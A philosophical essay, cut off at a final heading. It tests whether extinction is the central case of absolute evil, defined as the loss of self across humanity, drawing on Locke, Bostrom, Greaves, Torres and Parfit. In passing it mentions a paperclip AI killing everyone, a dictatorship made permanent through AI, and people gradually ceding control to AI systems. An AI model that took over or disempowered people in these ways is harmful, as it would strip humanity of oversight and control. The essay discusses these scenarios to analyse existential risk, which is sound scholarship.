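# Absolute evil as the loss of self across humanity, and whether extinction is its central case

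## The claim and the words it rests on

"Absolute evil" means the worst that people can do or that can happen to them. Philosophers have taken more interest in evil since the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), part of the reason is that "wrong" and "bad" seemed too weak for genocide and torture. One proposed definition of absolute evil is the loss of self by all of humanity. Loss of self means the end of whatever makes someone a self, so on this definition how much people suffer and how many die matter only indirectly. The wording has no standard source. The most similar account of absolute evil is the one the political theorist Hannah Arendt drew from the Nazi camps, which she argued made human beings superfluous.

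The definition combines two claims, that the worst outcome is a loss of self and that this loss must befall all of humanity. The first claim would be false if some outcome that left every self intact, such as endless torment, were worse. The second would be false if destroying some people's selves, while the rest of the world carried on, already amounted to absolute evil. The definition leaves open a third claim, that extinction is the central case of such a loss. Killing everyone ends every self, so it meets the definition. But selves might also end while human bodies go on living, so someone could accept the first two claims and still deny that extinction is the best guide to what they mean.

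### Evil, badness and "absolute"

The word "evil" has a broad and a narrow use. In the broad use, any bad state of affairs is an evil, even a toothache. Theologians need this sense when they ask why a good God permits suffering. The narrow use covers only the most despicable actions, characters and events, and it applies only to moral agents and what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* observes that, outside theology, many people hesitate to call a hurricane or a meteor strike evil. In *A Theory of Evil*, Colin McGinn rejects the idea of natural evil and defines evil as the intentional destruction of the good by someone who recognises it as good. On his account, a child's death from cancer is horrible but not evil if no one willed it.

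Evil in the narrow sense is a wrong that someone does, while badness is how poor an outcome is. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone in one city, and an army kills everyone just as painfully in another city of the same size. The two outcomes may be equally bad, but only the second is evil in the narrow sense.

An act may also be evil without harming anyone. If the police stop a bomber at the door of a crowded room, nobody is harmed, yet some philosophers would call the attempt evil. (Others reply that it reveals an evil character without being an evil act.) In an example from McGinn that is closer to the present subject, a scientist slips a chemical into a rival's drink and lowers her intelligence. The rival might be quite happy with an average mind, and McGinn is not sure that she has been harmed, but he regards the act as plainly evil because it destroys something good. His doubt about the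 harm seems misplaced, since she has lost a capacity that she had reason to value, whether or not she misses it. Still, the example suggests that a victim's contentment afterwards does not settle what someone did to her.

"The loss of self by all of humanity" describes an outcome without identifying a wrongdoer. The philosopher Claudia Card defines evils as reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs, and the proposal includes only the harm. It could be repaired by adding an agent, so that absolute evil becomes the deliberate destruction of every self, or by reading "evil" broadly as the worst outcome and asking about culpability separately. The second repair is more useful for comparing cases, because the first would exclude the asteroid however bad it was.

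The idea that evil damages the self has a parallel in the work of John Kekes, another philosopher of evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a harm as serious when it interferes with a person's functioning as a full agent. Card instead calls a harm intolerable when those who suffer it could no longer regard their own lives as worth living. Her test is hard to apply to a being that no longer has experiences, because it has no point of view from which to find its life intolerable.

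"Absolute" is ambiguous too. It can mean the worst possible evil on a scale that includes lesser ones, or an evil different in kind from everything on that scale. Philosophers have had a similar argument about evil actions. Luke Russell holds that an evil action is simply a very wrongful one. Hillel Steiner thinks that evil has an extra quality, the wrongdoer's pleasure, which ordinary wrongs lack completely. Todd Calder has a weaker requirement for a difference in kind, which is that two concepts do not share all their essential properties. The entry on kinds of evil compares an ordinary wrong to making a bad move or cheating in chess, and one conception of radical evil to crushing the opponent's pieces and overturning the table.

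What counts as an objection depends on what "absolute" means. If it means worst possible, a single worse outcome refutes the definition. If it means different in kind, a worse outcome does not refute it, but the requirement that all of humanity be affected becomes hard to justify, because destroying one person's self would already differ in kind from other harms and further victims would only add to the scale. A defender might answer that the loss of the last self is special because nobody would remain to remember or restore the others. That answer relies largely on the loss being permanent, whereas the definition relies on the number of people affected.

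### Three senses of "self"

In the thinnest sense, a self is a subject of experience, meaning a being for whom there is something it is like to exist. A newborn baby is a self in this sense, and a dog very probably is too.

The middle sense is that of a person: a subject that is aware of itself over time and has its own memories, plans and reasons. The idea goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who described a person in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694) as a thinking, intelligent being, with reason and reflection, that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Locke held that a person continues over time through consciousness, and that neither the same body nor the same soul is enough. On his view, if a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, the person in that body would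 be the prince. Locke also treated "person" as a legal term, because a being must be able to recognize its past actions as its own before it can answer for them.

In the fullest sense, a self is a free agent, a person who can begin something of their own and whom others recognise as able to do so. Because free agency depends partly on this recognition, other people can take it away without touching the brain.

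A woman with dementia can lose her self in each of the three senses at a different time, all before she dies. Early in the illness, a court may hand her affairs to a guardian. She remembers her life and knows what she wants done with her house, but her decisions no longer count. She is still a person, though much less of a free agent. Some years later, she no longer knows her children or makes plans. She still enjoys warmth and startles in fear when a door slams, so she remains a subject of experience, but she has lost most of what Locke meant by a person. If she then falls into a dreamless coma from which she will never wake, there is no longer a subject either, although her heart is still beating.

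Her family may well protest that she was the same person throughout. They might mean the same living body, or the same mother, and Locke's definition does not show that they are wrong to care about those things. It also does not show that she has lost her rights. The definition picks out one group of capacities, and we would need a further argument to establish how much they matter. Loss of self is the end of these capacities, so someone in dreamless sleep, who has no experiences for some hours but still has the capacities, has not lost a self.

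A non-person, in the technical sense, is a being that continues from or replaces a human being but is not a person. The term covers both a creature that feels pain and a machine that feels nothing, so a claim that humanity has turned into non-persons is incomplete if it leaves out which kind.

### "Extinction" and "humanity"

Émile P. Torres's *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) distinguishes three senses of "extinction". Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction also requires that the species leave no successors. Normative extinction occurs if humanity has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that one considers very important. The paper argues against transhumanists and others who, according to Torres, would accept terminal extinction so long as the right successors followed. The distinctions are sound whether or not that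 charge is fair. Without an adjective, "extinction" here means terminal extinction.

In one of Torres's scenarios, genetic engineering produces a posthuman species that does not age, over one or two generations, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction. If the posthumans are conscious and meet every other requirement for a worthy successor, it is not normative extinction either, and those who define "humanity" to include worthy successors will say that humanity has survived. If the successors were instead intelligent machines without consciousness, *Homo sapiens* would still have died out and left successors, but anyone who thinks that value depends on consciousness would regard the result as normative extinction.

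Torres also applies the terms to an artificial intelligence that kills everyone to make paperclips. Since the machine outlives its makers, it counts as their successor, and final extinction has not occurred. This verdict is less perverse than it sounds, because "successor" means only something that comes after.

The meaning of "humanity" is no more settled. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary definition, all living human beings, and tests it against some possible futures. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being leads a wretched life, because of a ruined climate, for example, or a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in each of them, but Finneron-Burns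 thinks we might well say humanity is over.

One response is to define humanity by what humans can do. Of two philosophers who work on existential risk, Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans gave rise to. On these definitions, humanity could continue without humans, for instance as uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers with their memories, values and consciousness intact. Finneron-Burns disagrees and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. Which species thinks and makes art may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us that our own does. This explains why people would mind being replaced, but it is less clear that it supports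 her conclusion that a world of thriving uploads without humans is no better than human extinction.

The table applies both sets of terms to the same futures.

| Future | Terminal extinction (Torres) | Final extinction (Torres) | Normative extinction (Torres) | End of humanity (Finneron-Burns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | No, there are no successors | Yes |
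| Conscious uploads replace everyone | Yes | No | Only if successors ought to have human bodies | Yes |
| Unconscious machines replace everyone | Yes | No | Yes, if consciousness matters | Yes |
| A virus destroys everyone's reason | No | No | Only if the altered humans count as successors | Yes |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | No | No | No, there are no successors | Yes |

Torres's types of extinction don't cover the virus case. Normative extinction requires successors, but the people damaged by the virus are still the same individuals and the same species. A change that strips living people of personhood can therefore be as deep as any replacement of humanity and still not count as extinction of any type.

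"Loss of self by all of humanity" is clearer if it means that every human being loses their self, because the three senses of "self" apply to individuals. The phrase could also describe a loss to humanity as something over and above its members. Finneron-Burns discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which human generations follow one another, each starting from scratch and unaware that earlier ones ever existed. Everyone in that world could be a person and a free agent, but humanity as a continuing whole would have lost its shared memory.

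### "Central case" and five questions

Legal philosophers have given "central case" a fairly exact meaning. The lecture slides *Central Case Methodology* explain that, in John Finnis's method, central cases are the instances a theory is mainly meant to explain, and the other instances are understood as defective versions of them. *Central and Peripheral Cases and the Moral Point of View* (Hočevar, 2008) adds that central and peripheral cases correspond to focal and peripheral meanings of the word. In ordinary speech, the phrase may also mean the most likely instance, or the one people use as a standard for judging how bad the others are.

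For poisoning, the example that defines the concept might be a murder with arsenic, the most common instance an accidental overdose, and the standard of severity a poisoned reservoir. Extinction could likewise be central in one of these ways and not the others. If it defined the concept of losing the self across humanity, a world of mindless survivors would have to count as an incomplete extinction. If it were only the most likely route to such a loss, that would not tell us what the loss consists in. Extinction might also serve only as a measure of severity, much as Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces, places the permanent and drastic destruction of potential beside extinction.

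To compare futures as unlike as an asteroid strike and a world dictatorship, it helps to put the same five questions to each.

1. Who is left? Humans, subjects of experience, persons and free agents need separate counts, since a world could contain billions of humans and no free agents.
2. What does each existing individual lose? Someone who dies loses all further experience, while someone whose memory fails may keep experience and lose her plans. A being that comes into existence after the change has lost nothing it ever had.
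3. What future is lost? The answer may include people who would have been born and work that others would have finished. Philosophers disagree about whether such losses count when nobody is there to bear them.
4. Is the loss permanent? If a virus took away the reason of everyone alive but their children grew up unaffected, every living person would have lost their self in the middle sense, and humanity would still recover.
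5. Did someone do it, and with whose consent? The answer is not always a simple yes or no, because governments, corporations and markets can produce harms for which no individual is fully responsible. Consent is equally uneven. Parents might freely choose to have posthuman children, or an army might force them to, and the children would be the same in both cases and would have agreed to neither.

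## Existing definitions of the worst outcome

Most published definitions of the worst outcome for humanity apply whether or not anyone is to blame. The Serbian philosopher Svetozar Stojanović's account is an exception because it concerns humanity destroying itself. He also used the phrase "absolute evil", which does not appear in the better-known definitions.

### Self-destruction

Stojanović's *From Relative to Absolute Evil* (2005) treats the ability to destroy ourselves as humanity's most basic characteristic, and divides our whole existence into the time before we had it and the time after. Nuclear war is only one of the dangers he has in mind. He also worries about chemical and biological weapons, about terrorists who want an apocalypse, and about accidents, because nobody has ever built a perfect machine. (The publisher's website credits the essay to Predrag Cicovacki, who edited the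 volume, but the book's table of contents lists Stojanović.)

The subject occupied Stojanović for most of his career. *Apocalypse Without Revelation* (Prnjat, 2012) describes it as the only constant across the philosophical and political phases of his thought. His book *Humanic?* (2000), whose title plays on *Titanic*, covers the destruction of a large part of humanity as well as all of it.

The summary of the 2005 essay does not define absolute evil, but comes closest when it calls for "absolutization of the value of the survival of human species". If survival has absolute value, humanity's self-destruction is presumably the absolute evil. A late conversation with him, published as Nikitović's *Living in the shadow of apocalyptic roulette* (2010), also makes the bare existence of humankind the most important goal.

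Stojanović was arguing against postmodernists, who in his view had made all truths and values relative. By "absolute" he may therefore have meant "holding from every perspective" rather than "worst possible" or "different in kind". A value can be absolute in this sense without outranking all others. Reading it as a ranking has the unattractive consequence that a regime that kept the species going by destroying everyone's reason, or by torturing people for ever, would still be better than extinction. Under the loss-of-self definition, destroying everyone's reason is an absolute evil, but torturing people for ever is not, provided that they remain persons.

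Self-destruction also excludes natural disasters, such as an asteroid strike that ends the species.

### Existential risk and ultimate harm

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the asteroid, but it does not require everyone to die. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people a risk threatens, from one person to all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is endurable if people can recover from the disaster or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving them little chance of the life they aspire to. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, where the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

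Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. They fit the three senses of "self" well, although he does not make the comparison. Death ends the subject of experience. A severe enough brain injury ends the person but may leave the subject. A life sentence leaves the person intact but takes away most of what a free agent can do. For Bostrom, these outcomes all involve lost potential, which can disappear even if every self remains.

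He classifies existential disasters into four types. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a successor with much greater capacities. In a "shriek", some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value. An existential disaster can therefore happen without anyone losing a self in any sense. For example, if humanity stayed at today's level of technology for a million years and nothing could ever change this, it would be a crunch, even if people were free and reasonably content throughout.

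*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) reconstructs a slightly different version of the definition, from 2013. In this version, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or permanently loses most of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes it explicit that potential is a matter of value. For example, a civilisation that filled the galaxy with prisons would have developed a great deal without fulfilling its potential.

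Even extinction counts as an existential disaster only if being alive is no worse than not existing. Bostrom's definition of a bang assumes this. He remarks that if it really were better not to exist, we should not call it an existential disaster if everyone decided to stop having children.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the global scope of Bostrom's definition excludes every atrocity in recorded history. Bostrom classes genocide as a local terminal risk, and writes that for humankind as a whole even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter replies that those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, which already looks like a permanent limit on humanity's potential.

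This reply confuses what the perpetrators want with what they achieve. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be endurable because humanity could recover, but on his definition a Reich that lasted forever could well be an existential disaster. The chapter is also wrong to claim that only an event that left nobody to observe it could qualify, since people would live through a crunch.

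The complaint about scope is stronger when we apply it to evil. If killing a people is terminal for that people, we need a reason to reserve a special name for the global case. Bostrom's reason is that humanity can learn from disasters it survives but cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error. This is a good reason to plan for existential risks separately, but it does not show that the global case is a different kind of evil. A defender of the loss-of-self definition therefore cannot use it to explain why the loss must reach all of humanity.

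Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Greaves considers essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 version. Ord does not mention extinction because that would be superfluous. If humanity dies out, its potential is lost too. Under this definition, extinction is one of several ways to lose that potential, alongside inescapable dystopias.

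The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu define "ultimate harm" without using the word "potential", as an event or series of events that makes worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. The definition does not mention humans, so if wild animals have worthwhile lives, a virus that killed every human and nothing else would not be an ultimate harm. An event that left everyone unable to remember or plan, but still able to enjoy the sunshine, would not be one either if such lives are worthwhile. Ultimate harm also has no degrees. The definition treats an empty planet and a planet full of creatures in agony alike, because both lack worthwhile life.

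### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and revises it until it covers the cases that worry people. Her first objection is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Her second is that the species itself does not matter from an impartial point of view. Our descendants might evolve into another species, or enhanced posthumans or artificial intelligences might replace us, and this need not be a catastrophe as long as they have what made humans special. For Greaves, this is intelligence together with an unusually high degree of sentience, by which she means capacity for well-being. She could therefore accept some of the futures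 that Torres calls terminal extinction.

Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". A definition based on "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would count an empty Earth as a catastrophe even if people had settled other planets and lived equally well there. Ultimate harm has the same problem because it refers to "this planet". Greaves's definition specifies "Earth-originating" life because our extinction would be no less of a catastrophe if unrelated aliens were thriving in another galaxy.

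This version handles some cases in which people survive without their minds. Finneron-Burns's virus, which takes away everyone's reason, would leave *Homo sapiens* alive but would arguably end intelligent, sentient life. Intelligent machines that felt nothing would not continue it either, though Greaves adds that a takeover by such machines might still not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of beings with good lives. However, intelligence and sentience are not enough for personhood. If everyone merged into one mind that thought and felt, intelligent, sentient life would continue even though no separate person remained.

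Greaves finds the definition too narrow for a different reason: it omits futures in which intelligent life survives but which are about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and leave most people with very poor lives. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

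In the climate example, every person alive could be a free agent with a decent life, but there would be far fewer people, and the total welfare of humanity would be much lower. Anyone who thinks the worst outcome must do something terrible to somebody will find it strange to put this example in the same category as a world dictatorship.

### Extinction as a yardstick

To include these futures, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anything goes extinct. In the first version of this definition, the event destroys a large part of the value that humanity's future would have had. That value is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

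If a good future is worth 100 and immediate, painless extinction is worth 0 (both numbers are invented), the fraction of value lost in an outcome worth x is (100 − x) / 100.

| Outcome | Invented value | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|
| A good future | 100 | 0 |
| A poor dictatorship that never ends | 10 | 0.9 |
| Immediate, painless extinction | 0 | 1 |
| A century of mass torture, then a good future | −50 | 1.5 |
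| Torture that never ends | −200 | 3 |

Extinction scores 1 on this scale because, by definition, it loses the whole value of the future. An outcome can score higher if it is worse than nothing, so an extinction in which people died in pain would score slightly above 1. The scale has no maximum, because more people could always suffer, or suffer for longer.

The choice of zero doesn't affect the result. If we added 50 to every value, a good future would be worth 150, the dictatorship 60 and extinction 50, and the dictatorship would still lose 90 of the 100 points between a good future and extinction. The result does depend on how we value each outcome relative to the others. Someone who thinks that any conscious life is better than none would never rate torture below extinction, and we could not prove them wrong with arithmetic. The example shows only that this way of measuring allows for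 something worse than extinction.

Greaves says the benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Some philosophers deny this, for example because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or because humans do so much harm to other animals. Suppose they are right and the future is worth only 2. An event that lowered it to 1 would then destroy half its value and might qualify as an existential catastrophe, although very little was at stake. If the future is worth −20, extinction is an improvement and the fraction of value destroyed stops making sense. Greaves says people with such views would need another benchmark. Those worried about animals might count only the value of human lives themselves, and ask how much of that an event destroys.

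Greaves therefore treats extinction as a central case only in the sense that she uses it as a standard for judging how severe other catastrophes are. This does not imply that other catastrophes are incomplete extinctions.

### Chance, potential and permanence

So far the definition depends on how things actually turn out. If a dictatorship conquers the world and collapses thirty years later, it may never have been an existential catastrophe, even if people had reason to feel hopeless. The definition can also count innocent acts as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road, where the delay changes which people are later born and this leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. She finds it only a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, because it does not follow that anyone should have acted differently, but she prefers a definition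 based on expected value.

Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling, and the future is worth 10 if it lasts and 100 if it falls. The expected value is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100, or 10.9. If a secure good future is worth 100, the takeover has destroyed about 89 per cent of the value. Greaves leaves the threshold for this loss vague on purpose and suggests that either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable. The loss in this example is just below 90 per cent and well above 50.

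Greaves uses a similar case to test what Bostrom and Ord mean by "potential". It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. But in the example the regime might fall, so the best possible future is still worth 100 and humanity has lost no potential, which can't be what they intend. It could also mean how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as it could. Many dictatorships would then not count as losses of potential, because they are disastrous precisely when people don't behave that well. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, and that saying so would be less confusing.

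Greaves also distinguishes a catastrophe from the discovery of one. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, while a resistance movement reasonably goes on hoping. Suppose the evidence gives the resistance an 80 per cent chance. With the same invented values, the expected value of the future is 82, and it drops to 10 if people learn the truth. If the discovery were judged by how much the news lowers expected value, it would itself be a catastrophe, since it removes 88 per cent of that value. Greaves avoids this by asking what the discovery would cause. It would not make the regime any more permanent, so the catastrophe happened at the takeover. The same distinction would apply to a permanent loss of self, which could be complete long before anyone realised it was permanent, or could leave no one able to realise it.

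In the definition Greaves finally prefers, an existential catastrophe causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She adds the word "permanent" to exclude the following case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, who all live in unrelieved torture and have no descendants. The sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. Like the century of torture in the table, this would, with enough victims, reduce the value of the future at least as much as extinction would.

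Her reason is practical, since the case is unrealistic and analysts of existential risk are concerned with lasting losses. She does not argue that temporary torture on that scale would be less bad than extinction. An existential catastrophe in her sense is therefore not simply the worst thing that could happen, and her definition should not be used unchanged as a definition of absolute evil. The kind of danger she sets aside, a risk of suffering far beyond anything that has yet existed, is called an "s-risk".

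### Keeping extinction separate

Putting extinction and dictatorship on one scale makes them easy to compare, but also makes it easier to treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that discussions of artificial intelligence often treat as one. Human extinction means that every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humans have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or restore a viable civilisation, although some may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity can no longer influence the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain that influence, even if people are healthy and rich.

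They argue for treating extinction separately because of the evidence needed to predict it. People live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive or adapt would fail. Showing that AI could cause a financial collapse or a regional war is not enough. Disempowerment needs a different argument because it could happen without a disaster. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them until they could no longer take the decisions back. A remote shelter stocked with food and seeds might help prevent extinction, but it would not prevent this loss of control.

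Sienicki and Sienicki are right that these claims need separate support, but their argument is about what someone must prove and has no bearing on which outcome is worst. Extinction also has the advantage, which they do not stress, that we can establish whether it has happened by counting, without first agreeing on what makes life valuable. Greaves observes that, of the definitions now in use, only those based on extinction contain no evaluative terms. This may explain why extinction is so often the standard example, even for people who think other outcomes would be as bad.

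Of the three outcomes, disempowerment comes closest to a loss of self in the fullest sense. The match is imperfect because disempowerment concerns humanity's influence over civilisation as a whole. Individuals might still choose their work, raise their children and run their towns after humanity had lost control of its long-term future.

### Measuring the loss and naming it

Greaves's definition measures how much value disappears without specifying what is valuable. The loss-of-self definition specifies what disappears, and it has no measure.

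Suppose a drug in the water supply makes everyone permanently happy and unable to remember yesterday or plan for tomorrow. Machines take care of them and of later generations. Someone who values only pleasure might rate this future at 120, better than the good future in the table. Someone who values memory, love and achievement might rate it at 5 and conclude that humanity had lost 95 per cent of what it had. Both could accept Greaves's definition, which would not settle who was right. The loss-of-self definition does not require them to agree on a number. Everyone has lost their self in the middle sense, since no persons remain. If that is the sense we intend, this future is absolute evil, however happy they are.

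A value-based definition is flexible enough to be useful when people disagree about ethics but need to discuss the same dangers. It also allows for degrees and probabilities. If a policy made dictatorship slightly less likely and extinction slightly more likely, we could at least say what we would need to know to evaluate it. The loss-of-self definition doesn't help with this, because it does not specify how much worse it is to lose one's experience than one's freedom, or what chance of either is tolerable.

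A descriptive definition tells us why an outcome is supposed to be terrible. If a child asked what was so bad about the drug, "nobody would know who they were any more" would be a better answer than "a large loss of value". Greaves discusses the choice between evaluative and descriptive definitions in general, and notes that we can replace some of the evaluative language with a description of the cases we think matter most. This makes a definition more informative and usually narrower, but it also builds in our own beliefs about value and the world, so somebody with other beliefs may find that it picks out the wrong cases.

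The loss-of-self definition takes that risk by declaring one kind of harm the worst. Endless torment that left every self intact would not count as absolute evil, although on Greaves's measure it could be several times as bad as extinction. A defender could reply that the measure assumes what is in dispute by putting torment and the loss of self on a single scale, and that "absolute" was supposed to mean an evil that no amount of anything else can equal. But then the defender must explain why losing a self is worse than any amount of pain without appealing to the value of the life that the self makes possible, because that would put the loss back on the scale.

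## Everyone dies: extinction with and without a catastrophe

Humanity might die out in several ways. A nuclear war and the famine after it might kill everyone over a few terrible years. A device might kill everyone at the same instant, without pain or warning. Or people all over the world might freely decide not to have children, and the last of them would die of old age about a century later. Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad and move straight on to ways of avoiding it. But the war and the decision not to have children have little in common besides extinction, so we should ask whether the same thing is wrong with both.

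### War, instant death and childlessness

The war ends every existing self early, in each of the three senses. It also causes enormous suffering, some of which may be unique to extinction. Torres points out that people in ordinary disasters can comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but people facing extinction could not.

Instant death removes the suffering but still ends every self. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we are not there to experience it, so on his view the device would harm nobody. Handfield, in *A good exit*, rejects this argument because death can deprive us of benefits whether or not we are there to notice. A woman who dies at thirty, when she would have had fifty more good years, loses those years. The same account implies that death does not harm someone if living longer would not make their life better overall, so a man with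 only a week of agony ahead of him may lose nothing by dying now.

The loss-of-self definition covers the dying man too, because his self ends as completely as the woman's. If her loss seems much worse than his, that is because of the lives they would otherwise have had, not the mere fact that a self has ended.

If humanity ends because one generation has no children, the members of that generation are still persons and free agents for as long as people usually are, and then they die. Once the last of them is dead, every human being has lost their self, so the childless ending seems to fit the definition. But if some of them had children and everyone in their generation still died on the same day, each of them would lose the same self at the same time. The world with children would even contain more losses of self, because all the later people would die too. So whatever is wrong with the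 childless ending, it isn't that anybody lost a self they would otherwise have kept.

A defender who says that what matters is that no selves remain is making a different claim, because an absence of selves doesn't happen to any self. There were no human selves a hundred million years ago either, and nobody had lost one. Under the definition, we therefore have a reason to condemn the war and the device, but no obvious complaint about extinction as such.

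In the childless ending, somebody or something still has to grow the food and run the hospitals when the youngest people alive are eighty. The choice may also be less free than it looks. A composer might not want children but still count on other people's children to listen to her music. If everyone reasoned as she did, humanity would die out although nobody had chosen extinction. To keep the case free of other harms, we have to suppose that machines look after the old and that everyone understands and accepts that humanity will end.

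### Two worlds

Torres uses a thought experiment to separate extinction from the number of deaths. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. An identical catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so a billion survive in World A and humanity dies out in World B.

According to equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for instance through deaths and suffering. Such views, one of which Torres holds with some qualifications, imply that the two catastrophes are equally bad and that a man who caused both did nothing extra wrong in World B. According to further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is missing afterwards, such as future happiness or discoveries, so the catastrophe in World B is worse, perhaps enormously so.

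The example works only if the suffering is equal too. In a realistic version, the survivors in World A would grieve and might go hungry, which could make its catastrophe worse than World B's on an equivalence view. The victims in World B might suffer more before they died if they knew that nobody would outlive them. These differences are unrelated to the value of humanity's future.

Ten billion selves end in each world, but on the loss-of-self definition only World B suffers an absolute evil, because everyone is lost only in World B. A defender of the definition would therefore agree with further-loss theorists that World B is worse, but could not explain this by the number of selves that end. If World B also had a billion people on a remote continent, unharmed by the catastrophe, it would become World A and no longer suffer an absolute evil, although none of the 10 billion victims would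 be any better off.

In an older comparison, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Most people would agree that peace is best and that killing everyone is worst. Parfit asked whether the step from peace to 99 per cent is greater or smaller than the step from 99 to 100. He expected most people to think the first step is greater, and he thought they were wrong.

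With a population of 8 billion, the war that kills 99 per cent causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 80 million. Counting deaths alone, the first loss is 99 times as large as the second. But the 80 million survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. That is more than a million lives for every person alive today.

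Parfit's comparison doesn't isolate extinction as well as Torres's does, since the war that kills everyone also kills more people. It also depends on the survivors recovering. If they struggled on for a few generations and then died out, the two wars would differ much less in how bad they are. But the comparison makes clear how large the further loss might be, if there is one.

### Counting future people

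The simplest reason to believe in a further loss is that future people would have had good lives. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

Here w₁ is the welfare of the first person, and N is the number of people who ever live. A life worth living adds just as much to the total however many people there already are. If a good life is worth 50 (an invented number), 10^16 good lives are worth 5 × 10^17. The deaths of 8 billion people, who lose at most 50 each, subtract at most 4 × 10^11. Almost all the badness of extinction would then lie in lives that never begin, and it would make little difference whether a war or a decision not to have children prevented them. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this consequence, and wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable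 crimes.

The total view doesn't make extinction special, though. If birth rates fell and only half as many people lived over the next million years, with the same quality of life, half the value of those years would be lost without extinction. The view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, a trillion people at a welfare level of 1 have a total welfare of one trillion, which is more than the 800 billion total for ten billion people at a level of 80.

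Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, connects this problem with wild animals. Humans have greatly reduced the number of wild vertebrates. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, and enough of them would exist in our absence, then on the total view a planet without us might be better. Mogensen does not claim that it would be, and some people think that wild animals' lives are mostly bad. But anyone who relies on the total view has to count the welfare of every creature, not only that of future humans.

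Other theories of population value can turn the further loss into a gain. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c)

If c is 10, a trillion future people at a welfare level of 8 contribute minus 2 trillion, even though all their lives are worth living. A theory that ranks outcomes by average welfare also counts against a future whose people are worse off than earlier generations.

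Perfectionists, who value excellence as well as or instead of welfare, might also prefer a shorter history. Mogensen suggests that the director Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, just after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same applies to humanity, a long and comfortable decline could be worse than an early end. But the example doesn't transfer easily to humanity, since a mediocre film made in 2300 would hardly make *Hamlet* a lesser achievement. Parfit concluded that the value of excellence favors a longer history, because he expected the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

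### Whether anyone could complain

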